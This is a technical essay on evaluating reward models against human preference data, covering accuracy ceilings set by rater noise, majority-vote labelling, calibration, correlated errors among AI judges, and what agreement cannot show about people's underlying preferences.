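A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat the agreement rate between two raters as the highest accuracy a model can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using simulated annotators who followed the same logistic curve. A model trained on their labels had an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model scored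 higher because it always gave the more likely answer, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one. In further simulations, they varied the annotators' thresholds and sensitivity, and hid from the model one of the two variables that the annotators used. The model still beat the agreement rate under a broad range of conditions.

Agreement does set limits on the ceiling. Let m = |2p − 1| be the margin between the vote shares on a pair. Two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals ½(1 + m²), and the best accuracy on the pair is ½(1 + m). Since m is at most 1, m² is never larger than m, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate. The average margin is also at most the square root of the average m². If A is the average agreement rate, then

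A ≤ ceiling ≤ ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

The ceiling equals A if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and it equals the upper limit if all pairs are equally hard.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that two of their experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons of research reports, and that their model matched 65.7% of the labels. They call agreement a "practical upper bound" on accuracy, but 71.4% is the lowest value the ceiling could have. If each label were a single vote, the ceiling could be as high as 82.7%. Their labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and with three votes the ceiling could be as high as about 92%. The model may have much more room to improve than they suggest. They also kept only the two best reports for each query, which makes the pairs closer in quality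 and the ceiling lower than for random pairs.

The same inequality applies to one person's repeated answers. The ten people who judged chatbot responses twice gave the same answer 68% of the time. At that rate, even a separate model built for each person could match at most 80% of their answers.

### Majority votes, filters and weights

Test sets often combine several votes into one label. For the running example, the table compares the perfect model with the one that reverses every close pair. The last row includes only pairs on which three raters agree.

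| Label | Perfect, γ = 1 | Flawed, γ = 1 | Perfect, γ = 0.5 | Flawed, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 71.5% | 66.5% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Majority of three | 76.8% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Majority of five | 78.9% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 66.4% |
| Unanimous vote of three | 90.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 75.2% |

Labeling each comparison by majority vote raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. If raters share the same utilities, enough votes would bring this ceiling to 100%. If their tastes differ, accuracy measures how well the model predicts the majority's choice rather than a randomly chosen person's preference.

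Keeping only unanimous pairs raises the ceiling more, but it also changes which pairs are in the test. With sensitivity 1, three raters agree on 69% of the wide pairs and 26% of the close ones, so close pairs fall from half of the test to 27%. The flawed model now scores 82.2%, although it still gets every close pair wrong. Filtering also removes most of the pairs on which people have conflicting tastes, so a high score doesn't show how the model handles them.

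This kind of filtering is common. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three annotators label each item and discarded 15% of items because the preferences conflicted. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept pairs of corrected texts on which three AI judges agreed. Four people then judged 50 kept and 50 discarded pairs, and reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. The filter therefore favoured clearer pairs, but the AI judges' unanimous labels matched the human consensus in only 77.4% of the kept pairs that had one.

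Another option is to weight the votes. If one item is better by Δ but nobody knows which, a vote from rater k multiplies the odds in favour of that rater's choice by e^(γ_kΔ), so the vote's weight should be proportional to the rater's sensitivity, γ_k. Suppose three raters have sensitivities of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The most sensitive rater outweighs the other two together, and the ceiling in the example is 79.0%, compared with 74.7% when votes count equally. But when raters disagree about what is good, those who follow the consensus get more weight, and a model scores higher on the test for agreeing with them.

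Researchers might also try to find and remove wrong labels, but *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how well this can work. If the true gap Δ is known and half of the labels have been reversed at random, any method that judges from a single label whether it was reversed will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^|Δ|) of the time, which is 12% at a gap of 2 and 45% at a gap of 0.2. Removing every label that a trusted reward model disagrees with would mostly remove honest votes on close pairs, and would raise the measured accuracy of any model that resembles the trusted one.

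### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that averaging min(p, 1 − p) gives an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error when the exact probabilities are known. Replacing p with the observed share of votes makes the estimated ceiling too high when each pair has only a few votes. With a single vote, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated ceiling is 100%.

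Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the estimate is never too low on average. With n votes per item, its bias shrinks roughly as 1/n for clear items but only as 1/√n for evenly split ones. They show that the bias is below 0.003 for a set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, but preference datasets rarely have that many votes per item.

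*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports two ceilings on accuracy for a dataset of graphic designs. Two groups of five professional designers compared images from four generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, which gave 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The first ceiling, 0.741, is supposed to be the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But the formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote when determining the majority.

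This matters when the vote is 3 to 2. The formula gives 0.6, but the correct value is 0.3, which we get by comparing each designer with the other four. For each of the three designers in the majority, the others are tied, which counts as half. For each of the two in the minority, the others are 3 to 1 against that designer, which counts as zero.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Formula in *TASTE* | Own vote left out |
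|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a model is always right on the 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on the rest. If the designers had chosen by coin toss, both formulas would give 0.6875, even though no model could then do better than 0.5.

A better estimate allows for chance in the votes. If p follows a Beta(2.8, 2.8) distribution across pairs, five independent votes would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 in almost exactly the observed proportions. The accuracy ceiling would then be about 0.66 for predicting one designer's vote and about 0.76 for predicting the majority of five. The two published figures are therefore too high for a single vote but happen to be about right for a majority, which is the label the study's tests use.

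This estimate treats the five designers as random draws from a larger population, but the same five judged every pair within a group, so a model could learn their particular tastes and score above 0.76. Zhu and colleagues found that majority cycles were no more common than expected by chance, and argue from this that the designers do not form factions with conflicting tastes. But if three of the five shared a ranking, there would be no cycles either, because the majority would always follow that ranking.

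The ceiling does not limit current models on this task. Nine existing models scored between 0.499 and 0.543, and the best model trained on the data scored 0.611. That model was right on only 65.3% of the unanimous pairs, where the labels were least noisy.

The estimate is even less certain when there are more than two label categories. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a dataset with about 3.4 labels per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated Bayes error ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the method, so the same classifier could look far from the ceiling or already at it.

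### Scoring with rater parameters

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, not on the size of the gap. In the running example with sensitivity 1, a model that orders every pair correctly but gives each a score gap of 2 reaches the maximum accuracy of 71.5%. Its log loss is 0.696, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss, while the true utilities give 0.527.

If the data identify the raters, log loss can also account for their noise. The procedure is to estimate each rater's sensitivity on some of their answers, with the reward model's scores held fixed, and then compute the average of

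−ln σ(γ_k(r_chosen − r_rejected))

on the rest. Suppose that half of the answers come from a rater with sensitivity 0.5 and half from one with sensitivity 2. With the true utilities and the best common sensitivity, the log loss is 0.549. With separate sensitivities, it is 0.509. The accuracy is the same in both cases. Position bias can go into the formula in the same way.

A bad reward model makes every rater look noisy. A fair comparison of two reward models therefore requires fitting the same kinds of rater parameters for each, then comparing their log loss on the same answers.

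Accuracy can also be reported separately for wide and close pairs. The flawed model scores 88.1% on the wide pairs, which is the ceiling, and 45.0% on the close pairs, where the ceiling is 55.0%. This makes the fault obvious, but the gaps must be estimated from votes that weren't used for the labels, or from a separate model. If the same votes are used to label and sort the pairs, some evenly matched pairs will look wide by chance, since five independent votes on such a pair are unanimous one time in sixteen.

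Measuring a reward model's accuracy separately for each rater can reveal people whom the model serves badly. The highest achievable accuracy is lower for noisier raters, so a low score is concerning mainly if the rater gives consistent answers to repeated comparisons.

### Calibration is relative to the raters

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that raters prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs for which the model predicts 0.8. *RewardUQ* (2026) measures this by grouping predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction with the observed frequency in each bin. It includes every comparison twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

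A model can only be calibrated to particular raters. If its scores equal the true utilities, then at a gap of 2 it predicts that raters will choose the better response with probability 0.881, which is correct for raters with sensitivity 1. Raters with sensitivity 0.5 would choose it only 73.1% of the time, so the model would look overconfident. Halving every score would correct this without changing the ranking of the responses or the relative sizes of the gaps, because the raters' sensitivity affects only the scale of the scores.

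Different tastes affect the scale too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, so a calibrated prediction of 0.55 doesn't show why the raters were split. A model calibrated for a panel can also be miscalibrated for every rater in it. At a gap of 2, raters with sensitivities of 0.5 and 2 choose the better response 73.1% and 98.2% of the time, while the calibrated prediction for the two together is 85.7%.

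The labels must be individual votes or vote shares. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested a hypothetical classifier that predicted exactly how 100 people had divided over each item. Judged against majority labels, it was always right but only moderately confident, so it had a calibration error of 0.25. An ordinary language model had an error of 0.14. Adjusting its temperature reduced this error to 0.03, but reduced the average distance between its predictions and the human vote shares only from 0.26 to 0.22.

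Good calibration alone is also not enough. Ushio and colleagues note that a constant prediction equal to the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. When a test includes every pair in both orders, that frequency is one half, so a model that always predicts one half is perfectly calibrated without using any information about the responses.

The raters may also be AI models. *Judging with Confidence* tests its AI judges on 1,000 prompts, each labeled ten times by Gemini-2.5-Flash. A judge that matches the label frequencies has learned how Gemini's answers vary, which may differ from how people's preferences vary.

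### How current benchmarks choose their labels

Many benchmarks avoid noisy preferences by using answers that someone can check. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, chose this approach because human preferences are subjective. For most of the benchmark, the model must pick one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels come from different sources:

- For instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, a program checks whether the response complies.
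- For mathematics, the researchers used majority voting to find candidate answers and then checked every one by hand.
- For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate, and the researchers checked a sample.
- For safety, they used rubrics and checked every example by hand.
- For staying on topic, they generated the bad responses from slightly altered prompts.

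These labels largely remove the noise ceiling, so a low score is more likely to be due to model error. The best model averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. However, the benchmark measures whether a model identifies correct and appropriate responses, not how well it predicts people's preferences between two acceptable ones.

One part of the benchmark does test gaps between scores, using 102 questions that each have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the result, so this test doesn't depend on any rater's temperature.

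Even tests with checkable answers can contain wrong labels. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) examined 50 of the *RewardBench* items that the ten best models most often got wrong. A majority of three annotators agreed with the label on 98% of them, so wrong labels do not explain most of those failures.

Other benchmarks use AI judges and check a sample with people. For *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored records of agents' actions, and the researchers kept a pair only if a separate comparison confirmed the order. Two people who judged a sample had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a blind check of 5% of the 1,331 pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), human agreement was about 80%. If that figure held for the whole set, the ceiling on accuracy measured against one person's vote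 would be between 80% and 89%.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges with detailed rubrics to rank research reports. Three annotators then checked the rankings. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, and the researchers dropped the unresolved cases. This procedure reduces random errors, but the labels still reflect the rubrics and the AI judges that applied them.

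Tests against people's votes are still useful for checking whether a model predicts preferences. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on votes from a chatbot arena, excluding ties.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

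Even if the exact ceiling is unknown, it is at least as high as the better model's score, apart from sampling error, provided that model had not seen the votes. Rater noise therefore cannot explain the public model's 17-point deficit on coding.

### Scores above the ceiling

A score above the raters' agreement rate is not surprising, because the ceiling on accuracy is usually higher than that rate. GPT-4.1 matched 91.9% of the pairwise labels in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, which is higher than the annotators' agreement rate even after discussion. The labels came from AI judges and passed through several filters, so the annotators' agreement with one another does not limit how well a model can match the labels. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4.1 judges reports better than the annotators do.

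A score above a correctly calculated ceiling can be luck. On 500 pairs with a ceiling of 71.5%, the standard error is 2 points, and a perfect model would score above the ceiling about half the time. If the excess is too large for chance, the estimated ceiling may be too low. Ushio and colleagues describe an image test in which a model's error was lower than the estimated Bayes error. The test labels came from the original images, but the people whose votes set the ceiling had seen only shrunken copies. Comparing a score on majority labels with a ceiling for single votes creates the same kind of mismatch.

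The model may also have had information that the calculation left out. If two equally common types of rater have opposite tastes and make no mistakes, the ceiling is 50% for a model given only the responses, but 100% for one also given the rater's type. Another possible explanation is that the test labels were in the model's training data. Inoshita treats any score significantly above the ceiling as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked labels or mismatched tests.

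If p is the true probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses, no reward model with the same information has an expected accuracy on fresh votes above the average of max(p, 1 − p). A measured accuracy above that average therefore cannot mean that the model predicts the raters' preferences better than the true probabilities do.

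## What agreement with raters cannot show about underlying preferences

Suppose that a reward model reaches the accuracy ceiling on held-out votes, and that no other model has a lower log loss once each rater has a separate sensitivity. A developer may infer that the model matches the raters' underlying preferences. This inference needs four premises:

1. The rater parameters measure how often each rater errs, and not merely how often the rater disagrees with the others.
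2. The remaining errors are independent, so they cancel over many raters.
3. Raters have preferences before anyone asks, and their answers express them.
4. The raters share one set of preferences, or there is an agreed rule for combining several.

A reward model can predict votes very well when any of these is false.

### Reliability measured against the panel

Suppose four generalists and one expert compare pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, all five recognise the better answer. In the other 20%, the worse answer contains a plausible mistake that only the expert notices, and the generalists think that answer is better. Each rater chooses the answer they think is better 90% of the time. One reward model matches the generalists' opinion on every pair, and another matches the expert's. Both models give the two answers in each pair scores that differ by 2.2, so a rater with sensitivity 1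 would choose the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time.

| | Follows the generalists | Follows the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy on single votes | 86.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on majority votes | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Fitted sensitivity of each generalist | 1 | 0.48 |
| Fitted sensitivity of the expert | 0.48 | 1 |
| Log loss with fitted sensitivities | 0.375 | 0.523 |

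The expert agrees with the first model in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 of comparisons, or 74%. The log-odds of 0.74 are 1.05, and dividing them by the score gap of 2.2 gives a sensitivity of 0.48. The expert therefore looks about half as sensitive as the generalists, although all five raters are equally noisy. The first model is at the accuracy ceiling for single votes even though it gets a fifth of the pairs wrong.

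Correcting for rater noise does not reveal the mistake, because each rater's sensitivity is estimated relative to a particular set of scores. Under the second model, the generalists look noisy instead, and the fit is worse because there are four of them. If the developer weights votes by the first model's sensitivities, the expert's influence falls by half. As in the earlier example with a coding expert and two generalists, the comparisons do not show which rater is the expert.

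The same problem affects simpler measures of data quality. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha encourage researchers to remove annotators who disagree with the rest and to mistake the resulting consensus for quality. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, describes a remedy in which competence and labels are estimated separately for each demographic group. This protects a group whose members share a view, but a single dissenter within it would still look incompetent.

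*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy study in which two leading AI models from different companies assigned the same label to 67 of 90 items, a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. The two human readers had a kappa of 0.17 with each other, and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. A researcher who judged the models by their agreement with one another would have called them fairly reliable. The study does not show that the models were wrong, because the human labels are also a poor standard, with one reader agreeing little with any other rater.

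### Errors that raters share

Most models with rater parameters treat errors as independent given the utilities and those parameters. Xu, Tan and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and leave shared biases among similar judges to future work. An error common to all raters never appears as noise. If everyone overrates a response by 1, its fitted utility is 1 too high and the raters still look reliable.

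Partly shared errors reduce the value of additional raters. If the errors of n raters each have variance v, and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of n_eff independent errors would have variance v/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation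 with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On 1,000 *RewardBench* pairs, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges, and its majority vote was right on 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. The Dawid-Skene model did no better than the majority vote on those pairs.

Some of this correlation is compatible with a utility model, in which raters tend to make mistakes on the same close pairs. But when Kohli divided the sentence items into three difficulty levels based on how much people disagreed, difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, and with ten levels it explained 13.5%. The true share could be larger, because people's disagreement may be an imperfect guide to which items are hard for AI judges.

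Using judges from different companies lowered the correlation between them only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed each of its members.

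Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as AI panels. This comparison favours people because it treats the majority's label as correct, so a mistake that most people make is not counted as an error.

*Search Arena* (2025), in which people voted on answers from chatbots that search the web, provides direct evidence of such mistakes. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). A reward model that predicted these votes perfectly would reward irrelevant citations. Users of *SciArena* (2025), who compared answers based on scientific literature, preferred correctly attributed citations. They also favored long answers less strongly than *Search Arena* voters did (0.14 compared with 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research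 answers preferred fewer but more varied citations. The errors raters share evidently depend on who they are and what they are judging.

Length has a large effect on preferences even among people judging legal work. *JudgmentBench* reversed which output in each pair was longer and estimated that about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps the better output as much as brevity hurts it. *JudgmentBench* also notes that good legal work may need to be longer, so some of that 66% may be legitimate.

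Flattery is a weaker example than commonly thought. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were slightly more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from judges' shared errors without labels. They split the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for hidden factors that affect many judges. One factor should be quality, and the others may be shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. By default, the method treats the strongest factor as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8%. But if the judges' scores depend more on polished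 writing than on correctness, the method will treat polish as quality. For cases where the default may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest checks such as a small set of human-rated items.

### Answers without a settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) challenges the premise that people have a preference before they are asked about it. It draws on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave practically unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some answers are non-attitudes, which have no opinion behind them. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Still others are artifacts of the task, such as a score from someone who misunderstood it.

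Ghafouri and colleagues' first dataset is PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These shares do not show how common either is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also relies on the researchers' own view of whether a response gives anyone a basis for a preference.

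In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings of them differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority's harm judgement reversed on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings 13 points higher on average, which they take as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

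Bradley-Terry models with rater parameters can reasonably treat inconsistent answers as noise when the answers really are random. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, the votes split evenly and the fitted gap is zero, which is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. Treating inconsistency as noise is less convincing when answers depend systematically on wording, because a response that benefits from its wording gets a higher fitted utility, just as a long response does when all raters favour length.

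Another reply is that the inconsistencies come from inattention, but they persisted among people who had passed attention checks. A third is that such errors average out in large datasets and do not harm reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as unresolved and have not tested whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Both datasets also contain scores, and the researchers concede that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier.

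A rater's consistency does not prove that their ratings are valid. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may repeat their own answers every time. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, when clearer instructions might have removed it.

### A target that someone has to choose

When raters' preferences differ, "the underlying preference" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule for combining them. Of the three summaries of different lengths, the medium one had the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. A reward model that ranks it first is therefore correct by Borda count but not by average utility, and its accuracy at predicting votes is the same whichever rule is chosen.

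The rule must also specify whose answers count and under what conditions. A user of a search chatbot may at first prefer the answer with more citations, then prefer the other after opening the links. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients in the moment, at the expense of what would help them over time. We could show that a reward model misses a target such as "the average utility of adult users who have checked the sources", but "human preferences" is too vague to test a model against.

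### Means, variances and two thresholds

Absolute judgements can fix some of what comparisons leave open. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses them for Gaussian reward models, which predict a mean utility m and a standard deviation d for each response, as one version of distributional preference learning does. The first of two responses wins with probability

Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(d₁² + d₂²))

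The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as usual, which would be harmless if comparisons linked all the responses. But in typical reward-model data each pair is not linked to any other, and its votes determine only the ratio inside the brackets, not the two means and two deviations that make it up. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that the means differ by 0.71 and both deviations are 1, or that the means differ by 2.12 and both deviations are 3. The separate values the model assigns depend on how the network generalises across responses.

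The remedy is to collect judgements of whether each response exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding normal scores, so that q₁ = Φ(z₁) and q₂ = Φ(z₂). Then

m − t₁ = d z₁ and m − t₂ = d z₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives t₂ − t₁ = d(z₁ − z₂), so

d = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + d z₁

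Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities 0.933 and 0.691. The normal scores z₁ and z₂ are 1.5 and 0.5, so the deviation d and the mean m are both 2. The low threshold alone would not determine m and d, because a mean of 0.5 with a deviation of 1 also gives 0.933. The thresholds should be well apart, since otherwise z₁ and z₂ are nearly equal and small errors in them greatly change d. They should not be extreme either, because nearly every response would then fall on the same side.

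In simulations, where the anchor labels came from the true utilities, the method recovered both the means and the deviations. It outperformed the Gaussian model without anchors even after the researchers randomly changed 40% of the anchor labels.

### Anchors from other models

Preference datasets rarely include such threshold judgements, so the researchers generated them. They scored every response with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek models acting as judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows accuracy for eight-billion-parameter reward models trained on *MultiPref*. PPE-P tests how well a model predicts human preferences. The last two columns show how the model that scored the responses performed on its own.

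| Model and anchors | RewardBench | PPE-P | Source alone, RewardBench | Source alone, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, no anchors | 72.6% | 60.4% | | |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | | |
| Gaussian, Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 81.7% | 57.6% |

Anchors raised *RewardBench* scores by 2.4 to 4.8 points but changed accuracy on human preferences by at most 0.4 points in either direction. A smaller model trained on *HelpSteer3* gained more on human preferences, where its accuracy rose from 60.3% to between 61.4% and 63.0%.

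These gains may come from the anchor labels rather than from identifying the variance. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on *RewardBench*, and training on its labels transfers some of that knowledge to the new model. Training a model with a single score per response on the same labels would show how much the variance contributes. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash result is more encouraging on this point because the trained model did better than the judge that supplied its anchors.

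The source of the anchors also changes what the deviation means. The proof treats each anchor label as a random draw from the response's distribution of utilities, as if a different person judged it each time. In the experiments, each label depends only on whether the response's fixed score is above a threshold, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. To the extent that the anchors determine the deviation, it measures how hard Skywork's or DeepSeek's score is to predict from the text. The simulation changes labels at random, which does not test for this problem or for a bias that the anchor source shares with the raters.

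The tests of further training are circular in a similar way. The researchers used their reward models to select responses and to train a language model, then measured success with another reward model, UltraRM-13B. The improvements they report are therefore improvements in agreement with UltraRM-13B.

Threshold judgements from people would be better evidence, but they would bring back the problem of some raters being stricter than others. If raters' thresholds vary with standard deviation τ, the formula returns √(d² + τ²) instead of d. When d and τ are both 1, the estimated deviation is 1.41, and nearly a third of it reflects differences in strictness.

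### Repeated answers, shared pairs and expert labels

Repeated answers from the same rater reveal wavering, and pairs that several raters share then show how much of their disagreement is stable. Let S be the rate at which raters repeat their own answer and B the rate at which two raters agree on the same pairs. If p is a rater's probability of choosing the first response, and answers are independent given the rater and the pair, then the variance of p across raters, averaged over pairs, is

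Var(p) = (S − B)/2

If raters repeat their own choices 68% of the time and agree with each other 60% of the time, then p, the probability that a rater chooses the first item in a pair, has a variance across raters of 0.04 on a typical pair, or a standard deviation of about 0.2. If both rates were 68%, raters' inconsistency with themselves would explain all the disagreement between them. We cannot tell from these rates whether a stable difference between raters comes from taste, position bias or a different reading of the instructions.

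When a rater changes an answer, the change may be a correction rather than noise. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had people mark errors in translations and later revise their own and other people's marks. They changed their own marks less, as expected, but they also found additional errors in translations they had already checked. Averaging the two passes would treat these corrections as random variation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found slight preferences so unstable that it tested models only on pairs where people had called one response much better. Excluding the other pairs gives cleaner labels but leaves out the comparisons where people's preferences are least settled.

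Repeated ratings are cheap to collect from AI judges but much less useful than those from human raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings provided only as much information as between one and two independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item usually misjudges it again. For the most consistent model, even unlimited repetition would provide only as much information as 1.13 independent ratings.

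Finding errors that a whole panel shares requires outside information, such as pairs with known answers. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), people picked the correct response in 74% of 2,143 votes on questions with a definite answer. Two AI models had to agree on which responses were correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the models' own. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided this problem by planting one to three factual errors in one of two long responses. Three annotators chose the other response 77% of the time on average, excluding ties. All three would be wrong on about 1% of pairs if their mistakes were independent, and on 23% if they were wrong on exactly the same pairs. Telling which case is closer to the truth requires each annotator's individual answers.

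Expert labels serve the same purpose when nobody can plant an error. In the example with four generalists, a second expert who notices the same mistakes would agree with the first reward model on 74% of pairs and with the second on 90%. About 27 random pairs would separate the two models by two standard errors, and fewer would be enough if the expert judged only pairs on which the models disagree. Xu, Zeng and colleagues similarly use trusted labels to decide whether to correct a judge's feature bias. In both cases, trust in the expert has to rest on evidence from outside the comparisons, such as the expert's record on questions with known answers.

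Experts may have no such record on matters of taste, and they disagree too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that an evaluation should capture disagreement among experts rather than treat it only as a flaw in the data. Weighting experts by their agreement with one another would again make a dissenting expert look unreliable.
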